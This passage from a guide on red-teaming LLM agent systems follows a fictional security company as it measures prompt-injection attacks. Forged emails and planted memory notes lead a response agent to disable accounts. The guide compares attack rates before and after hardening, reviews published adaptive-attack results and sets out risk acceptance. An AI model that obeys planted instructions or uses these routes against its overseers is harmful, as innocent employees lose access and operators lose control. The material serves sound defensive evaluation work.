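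An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts at a 5% success rate still has a 92% chance of locking someone out. Even at the low end of the interval, the chance is 58%. But the repair raised the average number of attempts an attacker needs from about three to 20. Each attempt now also takes a series of failed logins, and 50 such series against one director would probably attract attention. An attacker who doesn't mind which employee gets locked out could spread them over many accounts.

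All three successes against the repaired system came from the 60 attempts that used the new emails. The counts alone don't make it certain that the new emails work better than the old ones, because three successes falling at random among the 120 attempts would all land in the same group of 60 about one time in four. The traces, however, show that they do. When the tester replayed the old emails, there was no alert, so the account field stayed blank and the response agent had nothing to disable, whereas the new emails get the field filled.

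The company reopens F1's record and changes its status from "fixed" back to "mitigated". An outsider's email can no longer name a victim, but it still helps determine whether the response agent acts, and nobody checks that influence.

### Running the same attacks on both versions

In a paired test, the team runs each attack on both the old and new versions and looks at the attacks whose results differ. All 18 emails that succeeded against the old version fail against the new one, and no email changed the other way. If the repair had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 18 favouring the repair would be one in 262,144.

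Pairing matters more when the improvement is modest. Suppose a team attacks 40 tasks and breaks 20 before hardening and 14 afterwards. Treated as two separate samples, the rates differ by 15 points with a standard error of 11, so the fall could easily be luck. But if the 14 tasks were all among the original 20, six tasks became safe and none became vulnerable. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all six would go the same way only 3% of the time. The totals would be the same if 12 tasks had become safe and six others had become vulnerable, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 24% of the time, and the team would have six new problems to investigate. Because an agent can respond differently to the same email, the team should run each task several times and compare the rates task by task.

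The company also runs the tester's 60 new emails against a saved copy of the old system, with the same failed logins, to check that the tester's attacks were as strong in the second round as in the first. On the old system, 21 succeed. If only three had succeeded, as on the repaired system, the fall from 30% to 5% would have been due to weaker attacks rather than the repair.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

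Developers often test a defence with a fixed set of known attacks because this takes little effort and is easy to repeat. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

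Two of the defences change the prompt. One marks the trusted text with special characters and tells the model to focus on it, and the other repeats the user's request after the outsider's text. AgentDojo's ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that kept revising its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. In a competition with over 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks against one defence and 178 against the other. These were the same kinds of attack that worked without any defence.

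These results come from a stricter test than most owners need. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample computing power to find out whether a defence holds at all, and they left open how much effort it takes to break. A defence that takes a criminal a month of work to break could be good enough to protect against a brief lockout. But a test with old attacks doesn't measure that effort either, so it can't replace having someone try to break the defence.

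Newer models are still vulnerable to attacks that adapt. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface* tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked any more, and most of the remaining successes came from programs that revised their attacks in response to the model's answers. In these tests the attacker was the user. An attacker who can only send an email sees less of the system's reaction, so may find it harder to adapt.

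The reverse problem occurs when a fixed set of attacks was tailored to the old system, which makes any replacement look better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a September report on tests of Claude Fable 5.1, includes a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan with 1,804 prompt injections from public competitions. Models that the contestants had attacked directly tend to do worse on it, so Anthropic leaves them out of the comparison.

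On this benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 0.3% chance of success against Fable 5.1 in coding tasks. In a different set of coding tasks, an attack program that had practised on those tasks succeeded in 57% of single attempts. The tasks differ and the practice was a large advantage, so neither figure measures the success rate in ordinary use. Still, a buyer who saw only the 0.3% would not know how much the result depends on the attacker.

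### Before and after in developers' own tests

Anthropic publishes results for the same model with and without certain safeguards, which is close to the comparison a system's owner needs. In most of these tests, the safeguards are probes, which are classifiers that inspect what a tool returns and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. The rows for Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) and Opus 4.8 come from reports by VentureBeat, a technology news site. The other rows come from the card for Fable 5.1. A scenario is one task with one attacker's goal, and it counts as broken if any attempt succeeds.

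| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without → with safeguards | Broken scenarios, without → with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, using a computer's screen | 200 | 17.8% on the first attempt without safeguards | 78.6% → 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | Rate is for single attempts | 7.03% → 2.09% | |
| Fable 5.1, coding, older attack program | 200 | 9.26% → 2.05% | 31 → 18 of 40 |
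| Fable 5.1, coding, stronger attack program | 200 | 56.87% → 12.80% | 38 → 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, using a computer's screen | 200 | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2 → 2 of 14 |
| Fable 5.1, web browser | 10 | 2.64% → 0% | 10 → 0 of 110 |

In the coding tests, the probes stopped nearly four fifths of the otherwise successful attempts from both attack programs. The number of scenarios broken at least once fell by 13 for the older program but by only two for the stronger one, which still succeeded often enough in 200 attempts to break nearly every scenario. The success rate per attempt is more useful to an owner whose attackers get one chance, and the number of scenarios broken is more useful if attackers can keep trying unnoticed.

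The two measures together also show how uneven the risk is. If the older program had succeeded in 2.05% of attempts in every scenario, it would have broken about 39 of the 40. It broke only 18, so its successes were concentrated in certain tasks. An owner would want to know which ones, since a few combinations of task and tool may account for most of the risk.

Comparisons between models are much less reliable than comparisons with and without probes. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 under the older attack program, which succeeded in 2.68% of attempts on Opus 5 and 9.26% on Fable 5.1. The order reversed under the stronger program, which succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on Opus 5 and 56.87% on Fable 5.1. An owner who switched to Opus 5 because of the first result might have made the system more vulnerable to the stronger program.

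Much of Fable 5.1's result reflects the behavior of an older model, Opus 4.8, which receives any request that a classifier flags as potentially helpful for hacking. Opus 4.8 received 95% of the requests in the test with the older attack program and about 64% in the test with the stronger one, and all of the stronger program's successful attacks went through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is very robust, because the classifier determined which requests it answered and may have sent the most aggressive ones to Opus 4.8. Gray Swan had also trained its program against earlier Claude models, so the attacks may have worked particularly well on Opus 4.8.

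Some of the changes are too small to mean anything. When Sonnet 5 worked without extended reasoning, turning on the probes raised the older program's success rate from 0.15% to 0.20%, or from about 12 to 16 successes in 8,000 attempts. The number of broken scenarios rose from four to seven. Probes are unlikely to help an attacker, so this is probably noise. Anthropic treats a difference between two and five successes in 2,800 attempts the same way.

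The zero in the browser test needs the same caution as F1's zero. The safeguard in that test was auto mode, which combines probes with a check on the agent's actions. The attacks came from testing an earlier model, Opus 4.7, and nobody revised them to defeat auto mode. By the rule of three, no successes in 1,100 attempts puts the success rate for these attacks below about 0.3%, but an attacker who studied auto mode might do better. The "before" figure is also somewhat artificial, because the product always runs the probes.

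Settings can change between rounds without anyone noticing. Gray Swan found that some earlier results labelled "without thinking" came from models that had used extended reasoning, because a default had changed. In a before-and-after test, a mistake like this could make a repair look better or worse than it is. The team should save the actual settings of every run instead of relying on the label.

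OpenAI's published claims are harder to apply to F1. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak comes from the user, whereas F1's attacker plants text in material that the system reads for someone else, so better resistance to jailbreaks doesn't guarantee better resistance to F1. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when injections arrived directly in the chat, but failed more often when they arrived through tools and outside content, as they do in F1.

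The Fable 5.1 card includes a Gray Swan benchmark result for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, which did best among other companies' models. Attacks on it had a 9.2% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts, compared with 1.0% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic had its blocking classifiers switched on. It understands that Gray Swan tested the other models as their makers offer them to the public, which may or may not include extra safeguards. This is a comparison of products in a report by one of the competitors, and it doesn't show whether Gemini has become safer.

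### What hardening costs

The company also has to measure how well the hardened system does its job, using the same version and settings as in the attack tests. Otherwise it could report the attack success rate with all safeguards on and the usefulness with them off, a combination that no single configuration achieves.

The company replays 50 past cases in which thieves had taken over an account. The old system locked 47 of the accounts without an analyst's help, and the hardened one locks 40. The whole difference comes from seven accounts that only the old system locked, and the paired test shows that this is unlikely to be chance. In all seven cases, the decisive evidence was in an employee's comment or the investigator's report, which the response agent can no longer act on alone.

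Those seven cases now wait for an analyst. If the number of takeovers and the wait for approval stay the same, this gives thieves about 21 extra minutes of access a week, compared with two and a half hours when analysts had to approve every lockout. The company should also report the longest wait, because the weekly average doesn't show that a thief who gets in at three in the morning has an hour.

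False alarms are the other ongoing burden. Suppose the hardened system holds 12 genuine tasks a week for approval, and an outsider's forged task turns up about once a month. Analysts will then see around 50 genuine tasks for every forged one. Reviewing the genuine tasks at five minutes each takes an hour a week, which is manageable. The bigger worry is that tired analysts will approve the forged one too.

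Yin and colleagues tested eight defences against prompt injection on 13 sets of tasks in early 2026 and concluded that the best available defences could not both stay highly useful and resist adaptive attacks. PIPETTE's retraining later did better on both usefulness and resistance with small models. But a general-purpose defence has to let the model read free text and act on it. The repair for F1 avoids part of that problem by giving up flexibility that the response agent seldom needs.

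A safeguard against one risk can increase another. In Anthropic's coding tests, the classifier that guards against misuse for hacking sent most requests to Opus 4.8, an older model, which followed the planted instructions. Anthropic says it is improving how its classifiers interact. An owner who adds a safeguard to a system of agents should rerun the tests for the other findings, because the safeguard may change which agent or model handles an attack.

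### Counts and averages that mislead

The number of open findings, which managers often use to track progress, can fall while serious weaknesses remain. In the invented company, narrowing F3's credential and rewriting the instructions for F4 would have halved the count, but a stranger could still have locked people out and hidden other attacks. The count also rises when a team looks harder. After the second round, the company has one more open record than before, although only its knowledge has changed. A manager who rewards a falling count gives the team a reason not to run such a round.

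Averaging success rates across findings is also misleading, because the average ignores severity. F1, F2 and F3 started at 30%, 15% and 100%, an average of 48%. Fixing only F3, which takes its rate to 0%, lowers the average to 15%. Cutting only F1, from 30% to 5%, lowers it to just 40%, even though F1 is the Critical finding. Severity scores are ordinal, so the company shouldn't average those either.

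Pooling old and new attacks can hide a weakness. In tests of F1 on the hardened system, 0 of 60 attacks succeeded with the old emails and 3 of 60 with the new ones, or 2.5% overall. If the company replayed the old emails 600 times and every attack failed, the pooled rate would fall below 0.5% with no change to the system. Automated regression tests repeat old attacks every night, so their results belong in a separate row.

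### A one-page comparison

The company prepares one page for each Critical or High finding. Each page lists the test conditions first, so that a reader can check whether the numbers below them are comparable. This is the page for F1.

| | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Outsider who can send email and cause log entries | Same, and knows the repair |
| Goal | Lock out the finance director | Same |
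| Time to design attacks | Three working days | Three working days |
| Safeguards during the test | None | Structured fields; approval set to automatic |
| Success | The response agent orders the account disabled | Same |
| Judge | A program that reads the command log | Same |
| Original emails | 18 of 60 (30%, interval 20 to 43%) | 0 of 60 (upper limit 5%) |
| New emails | 21 of 60 (35%, interval 24 to 48%) | 3 of 60 (5%, interval 2 to 14%) |
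| Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts | Nearly 100% | 92% |
| Real takeovers locked without an analyst | 47 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Genuine tasks held for approval | None | 12 a week |
| Extra access for thieves | None | About 21 minutes a week |
| Not tested | Planted log text that steers the investigator | Same |

The row for new emails matters most to the claim that the system is safer, because it compares the two versions under attacks designed by someone who knew about the repair. The 92% belongs directly below it, because a customer who read only that new emails now work a seventh as often could easily assume that a determined attacker would fail.

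For F1, the company can now tell its customers that locking someone out by email has become much harder, but that a persistent outsider could probably still do it. The fix for F2 needs its own round of new attacks. Until someone has tried to plant a note that passes the source check, the company can't say how much safer the case memory has become.

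## Residual risk: when accepting it is justified

In the second round of attacks, 3 of 60 new emails led the response agent to order the account disabled, so a stranger's email can still contribute to a lockout. The invented company therefore brings back analyst approval for every lockout in a case that contains a reported email. Analysts make mistakes too, so some risk remains, and someone has to decide whether the system may keep running with it.

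Residual risk is the risk that remains once the chosen measures are in place. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision, by someone with the authority to make it, to operate with a stated residual risk. Reid and colleagues follow the risk-management standard ISO 31000, which separates identifying and measuring risks from judging whether they are tolerable. They leave that judgement out of their guidance because it depends heavily on the organisation and the use.

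### What residual risk is not

Companies can easily file other things under "accepted".

| | What the company knows | What it should record | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual risk | The weakness, and what its measures leave over | A signed acceptance | F1 with structured fields and an analyst's approval |
| Unfixed finding | The weakness, but the chosen measures are not in place | An open finding with an owner | F2 before its repair |
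| Tolerated delay | The weakness, the repair and its date | A deadline, and the containment until then | F1 in the two weeks before its repair |
| Unknown weakness | At most that nobody has looked | A gap in coverage | Log text that might steer the investigator |

If the company recorded F2 as accepted, its engineers would stop working on the repair. A delay can also turn into an acceptance without anyone deciding to accept the risk. When a company has postponed the same repair three times, it should either start the work or have someone sign a statement accepting the risk.

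The system's owner cannot accept an unknown weakness, because there is nothing to describe. They can only decide to run the system with an untested link and limit the damage that any weakness there could do. F3's repair helps limit that damage because the investigator's credential now opens only one customer's logs, whatever planted text might make the investigator do.

### The alternatives to acceptance

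OWASP lists mitigating, transferring and avoiding a risk as the alternatives to accepting it. An owner can avoid a risk by restricting what the agents may do or by withdrawing them.

Transferring the risk does little for F1, because insurance could pay for a customer's losses but the employee still couldn't log in. Withdrawing the response agent's power to disable accounts would remove the agent's part in F1, but thieves would regain the two and a half extra hours of access a week that they had when analysts approved every lockout. They now get about 51 extra minutes a week. That is the 21 minutes measured after hardening plus another 30, because ten of the 40 takeovers that the hardened system locked by itself involved a reported email and now also wait for an analyst's approval.

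Restricting the response agent is more attractive. The company has its software refuse any order from the agent to disable the account of someone who can release payments, such as the finance director. An analyst can still lock such an account after speaking to the customer's security contact. Each customer has only a handful of these accounts, so the restriction causes little disruption, and it protects the people a fraudster would most want to lock out. The company still has to decide what to do about everyone else's accounts.

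### What remains of F1

Suppose attackers make 200 attempts a month across all customers, about ten times what the company expects in an ordinary month. If 5% of them lead to an order, ten forged requests reach the analysts. If the analysts wrongly approve 10% of those, one person a month loses access:

200 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 1

This multiplication is valid only if the analysts are as good at spotting these ten emails as they are at spotting forged emails in general. Suppose the analysts would approve the 20 most convincing of the 200 emails and reject the other 180, an error rate of 10%. The agents stop 190 of the 200, an error rate of 5%, but the ten they miss may all be among those 20. The analysts would then approve all ten, and ten people a month would lose access instead of one.

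The probability that both layers fail is the probability that the agents fail, multiplied by the probability that the analyst fails *when the agents have failed*. The analyst's error rate is probably higher than usual in those cases, as with two agents that run on the same model, because the same text reaches both layers. The approval screen shows the original email, so the attacker can try to persuade the analyst too. ZwillGen found in its own tests that human approval is more often a feature of the interface than a useful security boundary. An agent may describe a request too narrowly, or split a serious action into steps that each look harmless.

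A second layer is more independent if it relies on something the attacker did not write. The company therefore has analysts phone the account holder, using the number in the customer's directory, before they approve a lockout. It then measures how often the analysts wrongly approve forged requests based on emails that have already got past the agents. It slips 40 of these requests, all about volunteers' accounts, into the queue, and the analysts approve four. In all four cases, the account holder didn't answer the phone and the analyst locked the account to be safe.

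Four out of 40 is again 10%, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 23%. The agents' 5% rate has an interval of 2 to 14%. If both rates are at the top of their intervals, 200 attempts a month would produce about six wrong lockouts.

Even six is not an upper limit, because an attacker can send more emails. The company therefore adds a limit that does not depend on the number of attempts. Once analysts have approved ten lockouts in a month in cases with a reported email, the head of operations must approve each additional one. An attacker could use up the ten on purpose to delay legitimate lockouts, so the company requires this extra approval instead of blocking further lockouts.

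### The argument for acceptance

Acceptance is justified if six premises hold:

1. The owner can describe the risk and put a bound on it.
2. Reducing it further would cost more than it gains.
3. Someone would notice the harm and could reverse it.
4. The owner has considered the people who bear the risk.
5. The person who signs has the authority to do so.
6. The decision expires.

Like F1 and F4, a case where the argument should fail is a useful test. Suppose one customer is a hospital, and a reported email could lead the response agent to isolate the computer that displays patients' heart rates on a ward. As with F1, an analyst has to approve the action, but a mistake could kill someone.

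A bound on residual risk has to be compared with a tolerance, the most harm the owner is willing to accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses how 12 AI companies plan to manage catastrophic risks and gives two reasons for stating a tolerance openly. If a company doesn't, outsiders have to guess from its safeguards how much risk it accepts, and they can't easily tell when it lowers its standards. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining their tolerances.

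Before the second round, the invented company set its tolerance for F1 at an average of two wrong lockouts a month. The estimate of one is within that tolerance but the pessimistic estimate of six is not, so the company needs to find out quickly which is closer to the truth. It decides to reopen F1 if it finds three or more wrong lockouts in one month. If wrong lockouts occur independently at an average of m a month, the chance of exactly k in a given month is m^k × e^(−m) / k!. With an average of one, three or more occur in 8% of months, so the rule causes about one false alarm a year. With an average of six, the rule has a 94% chance of reopening F1 in the first month.

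For F4, someone has read the full instructions and found no secrets in them, and the company already assumes that every attacker has the text, so further leaks wouldn't add to the risk. For the ward, the company could estimate how often an analyst would approve a forged request, but a low frequency doesn't limit how badly the patient could be harmed.

The company reasonably decides against changing F1 to forbid analysts to lock an account until they have reached its holder. The rule would prevent mistakes like the four wrong approvals, but it would also delay the response to real takeovers, half of which happen at night, when the holder is asleep. In cases with a reported email, there are about 0.4 night takeovers a week. If each thief then has seven more hours, the rule gives thieves about 12 extra hours of access a month to prevent roughly one wrong lockout.

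Further work on F4 would gain nothing, because an attacker has no use for the text. More work would clearly help in the ward case, because a list of machines that the agent's software may never isolate would stop the response agent from causing this harm. The list would take perhaps a day to set up.

**Noticing and reversing harm.** Whenever the system disables an account, the directory software texts the account holder and the customer's administrator, who can restore the account in minutes. The message bypasses the orchestrator, because a false note planted through F2 could lead the orchestrator to close the alert. A payment that a fraudster obtains during the lockout may not be reversible, so F1 would fail this premise without the restriction on payment accounts.

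The premise is meant to keep harm from lasting or growing. F4 also fails it if we read it literally, because nobody can undo the leak, but this leak does no harm. The premise should therefore require any harm to be either reversible or negligible, and harm to a patient is neither.

**The people exposed.** F4 exposes only the security company. F1 mostly harms its customers' employees, while the company saves on analysts. The company therefore tells its customers how the attack works and how many wrong lockouts to expect, and lets each one choose to have analysts approve every lockout. The employees still don't choose for themselves, so this is weaker than getting their consent. The patients on the ward have probably never heard of the company and can't opt out.

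### Who may sign, and for how long

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the clearest rules on who can accept risk in its *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). The framework is written for federal agencies, but companies may use it voluntarily. It gives the decision to one senior manager, the authorising official, who can have other staff prepare the analysis but cannot delegate the decision itself. The official must consider harm to individuals and other organisations as well as to the agency.

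In the invented company, the head of operations accepts the remaining risk from F1 by signing for it. This person answers to the customers for the service, controls the budget for further repairs and can switch the response agent off. An engineer who can do none of these things could report the risk but not accept it. Nobody at the company has the authority to accept the risk of a patient dying on the ward.

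OWASP divides the work between two committees. The first rates each agent system as high, moderate or low risk before deployment and at every major change. The rating determines how much review the system gets, whether it needs more red teaming and whether the case goes to the second committee, a governance board. The board, which includes the head of security, the general counsel and a business leader, decides which kinds of agents may run in which environments and with what minimum controls. A committee brings in more knowledge than one person has, but each member can assume that someone else has checked the evidence.

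Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The invented company can make its decision-makers similarly identifiable on a small scale by having the red team's lead write a recommendation that the head of operations must answer in writing.

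OWASP places its gates before release, but the company discovered F1 when the system was already running. The company should treat lifting any restriction as a new release, because doing so exposes customers again.

An authorisation under NIST's framework comes with conditions and an end date. Agencies may drop the end date if their continuous monitoring is good enough. That exception is risky for a system built on language models, since a supplier may replace a model several times a year. The invented company's acceptance of F1 expires after 90 days. Its acceptance of F4 expires after a year, or sooner if someone edits the instructions, because a new version might contain a secret.

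Some events should end an acceptance early. OWASP calls for reassessment after a new agent, tool, model or memory store is added, and after new kinds of attack appear. It also warns that changes can combine to create a risk that separate reviews of each change would miss. Under NIST guidance, accepted weaknesses stay in the assessment report, and assessors add new results without altering the old ones. F1's record therefore keeps the original result of 18 successes in 60 attempts.

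### Acceptable risk in European law

The European Commission's *Article 9*, part of the EU's AI Act, requires the provider of a system classed as high-risk to bring both the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk to an acceptable level. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", control those it cannot eliminate, and inform the organisations that use the system. It must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set beforehand, as the invented company did with its tolerance of two lockouts.

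According to VDE, a German engineering association, the technical standard EN 18228 ranks safe design first, then protective measures, then information and training for users. A provider cannot just warn customers about F1 if it could have designed the weakness out. If the overall residual risk is unacceptable, the provider is not allowed to put the system on the market.

The six premises deal with one finding at a time, so a separate requirement covers overall risk. An owner could accept ten findings that each cause one wrong lockout a month, and the result would be ten wrong lockouts a month even though each acceptance looked reasonable on its own. The head of operations should therefore see a running total of the accepted risk before signing another acceptance.

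"Technically feasible" also sounds stricter than the premise about cost, but the article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and it calls for an appropriate balance between measures. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* likewise emphasises proportionality, with stricter controls for more severe risks. F1 could plausibly pass on that reading. Taken literally, the phrase would leave little risk to accept, because taking away the agent's power to disable accounts is always feasible. The ward would fail on either reading.

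The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used for purposes the Act lists, and from August 2, 2028 to AI covered by EU product-safety law. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, gives employment, education and critical infrastructure as examples of the listed purposes, and medical devices as an example of the covered products. For most systems already on the market by the relevant date, the duties apply only if the design changes significantly afterwards.

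The invented system may never fall under the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, on ai-act-law.eu, states that components meant solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. That removes the most obvious reason to class the system as high-risk, though a customer's use of it might provide another. The company can still meet the article's standard voluntarily.

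### Safety cases

Engineers call a written argument of this kind a safety case. Stelling and colleagues define it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. The writer divides one main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. For F1, the main claim could be that strangers' emails cause at most two wrong lockouts a month on average, each lasting less than an hour.

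Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument that such cases typically use for advanced AI. An inability argument is that the system cannot do the harmful thing. The company can use one for payment accounts, because the software rejects the order. A control argument is that safeguards prevent harm even if the system could cause it. For F1, the evidence is the test in which analysts wrongly approved 4 of 40 requests. An alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. This argument is weak against prompt injection, because the attacker's text can redirect a model that has no harmful tendencies of its own.

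A safety case makes it easier to find the claim that the rest depends on. A reviewer of F1's case would probably pick the claim that the analysts' 10% error rate applies to emails that have already fooled the agents. If the error rate on those emails were 60%, the estimate would rise from one lockout a month to six. But the person who writes a safety case usually wants it approved and may collect only favourable evidence, so someone else should have the job of refuting it.

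OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's safety cases. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after the breach of Hugging Face's systems and a finding that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's cases deal with far greater dangers than a locked account, but the invented company can use the same staged approach. It could require one version of F1's safety case before running the repaired system on a test copy, a stronger version before running it for one customer, and the full case before running it for all eight customers.

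### Whether prompt injection can be acceptable at all

In UK guidance, David C tells system owners to treat prompt injection as a lasting risk, and says that a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of LLMs. To find out, the owner should ask what the worst outcome would be if an attacker had direct access to every tool the model can call.

There is a good argument that this is still too permissive. Acceptance relies on an estimate, and an attacker can make that estimate wrong, as Nasr and colleagues did for most of the defences they re-examined. The 5% for F1 comes from one tester with three working days, and a more skilled attacker might reach 50%. The alternative is to give a model that reads a stranger's email only the stranger's privileges. The email could then never contribute to a lockout, so there would be no residual risk to accept.

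The history of SQL injection gives some support to the stricter view. David C recalls that many websites came to rely on databases before most of those sites had defences against SQL injection, and that a decade of break-ins followed before better practices took hold. He fears the same for prompt injection. Accepting a small risk may be sensible for one owner, but if thousands accept it, criminals have a reason to perfect the attack.

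One argument for accepting the risk is that companies already accept a similar weakness in people. Employees believe forged emails, and there is no known upper limit to a con artist's skill. Companies still let staff read email, but limit what one deceived employee can do alone. Refusing to use agents also harms people. In the invented company, stopping all four agents would give thieves 96 hours of access to customers' accounts every week.

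The disagreement is largely about whether the limit on harm depends on the model. If an email made every model in the invented system obey the attacker, the software would still block lockouts of payment accounts and leave the account field blank unless there had been a security alert. An analyst would still have to phone the account holder, and the head of operations would step in after ten lockouts. The 5% success rate therefore affects how often harm occurs but not the worst outcome, which is a reasonable basis for accepting F1. F1 would have been unacceptable even at a much lower success rate when the red team first found it, because the response agent would then disable any account on any task.

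This acceptance covers only text planted in emails. If an attacker plants the text in a log instead, the case may contain no reported email, and a lockout can go ahead without an analyst. Ten failed attempts are too few to rule this out, so the log route stays on the list of gaps until someone has tested it properly.

### Acceptance as a habit

Renewing a sign-off every 90 days can become routine. The head of operations may sign again because nothing went wrong last quarter, although perhaps nobody attacked. If each renewal also raised the limit on wrong lockouts by a fifth because the last limit caused no trouble, each increase would look small, but after two years the limit would be more than four times what it was at the start.

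Stelling and colleagues found signs of such drift among AI companies. Some weakened their safety commitments between versions without a clear justification, and without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a lower standard. Several companies also measure their risk relative to competitors, so standards could slip across the whole industry.

To guard against this, the invented company keeps the tolerance fixed unless the head of operations gives a written reason for changing it. The red team must run new attacks before an acceptance is renewed, because a quarter without incidents is weak evidence that the defences work. After two renewals, the chief executive has to sign instead. These rules can become routine too, so it helps to count refusals. If a manager has signed 30 acceptances and rejected none, the staff may be proposing only strong cases, or the manager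 may be signing without reading them.

### Whether a signed record creates liability

Lawyers may reasonably worry that a signed acceptance proves the company knew about a weakness and left it open. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The allegation doesn't establish what a company has to do, but it shows that what a company could have foreseen can become a central question.

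F1 would be foreseeable even if nobody signed the acceptance record, because the red team's report already describes it. Without the record, a court would see that the company knew about the weakness but would find less evidence that anyone had weighed it. A record can seriously harm the company's case if it shows that the company turned down a cheap and effective repair. That is a reason to make the repair, as with the list of ward machines.

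Legal penalties can also discourage clear commitments, because a vague promise is harder to violate than a precise one. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53, a law on the developers of the most advanced AI, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own published safety framework. The invented company isn't such a developer, but its lawyers may also prefer vague wording and try to replace "two lockouts a month" with "an acceptable level". The head of operations should resist, because with that wording nobody could tell whether the company had exceeded its limit.

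ZwillGen, a law firm, recommends checking whether findings match what a company has said about its security. If the invented company's brochure promises that outsiders cannot trigger a lockout, the company should correct the brochure before anyone signs.

### The acceptance record for F1

Someone who took no part in the decision must be able to tell from the record when the decision stops being valid, so several entries are numbers that staff can check. Some of these numbers track failed attacks, which David C recommends watching as an early warning. Attempts at F1 are easier to count now that they require failed logins.

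| Field | Entry for F1 |
|---|---|
| Risk accepted | An outsider's email, together with failed logins, leads to the lockout of an employee who cannot release payments |
| Signed by | The head of operations, by name |
| Owner | The engineer in charge of the response agent, by name |
| Estimate | One wrong lockout a month at 200 attempts; about six if both error rates are at the high ends of their intervals |
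| Bound | Tolerance of two in an average month; after ten approved lockouts in a month in cases with a reported email, the head of operations approves each further one |
| Assumptions | 5% of attempts lead to an order; analysts wrongly approve 10% of those; the rates hold for employees other than the director's stand-in |
| Measures that must stay in place | Structured fields; approval after a phone call; no automatic lockout of payment accounts; text messages that bypass the orchestrator |
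| Not covered | Text planted in alerts or logs; isolation of machines |
| People exposed | Employees of all eight customers; each customer has the estimate and can have analysts approve every lockout |
| Monitoring | Staff confirm every lockout with the account holder by the next working day, count failed-login series that coincide with a reported email, and put 40 forged requests to the analysts each quarter |
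| Expiry | 90 days after signing; renewal requires a round of new attacks |
| Events that reopen it at once | Three wrong lockouts in a month; more than 200 attempts in a month; a wrong lockout that lasts over an hour; a new model, field or link; a successful attack through planted log text |
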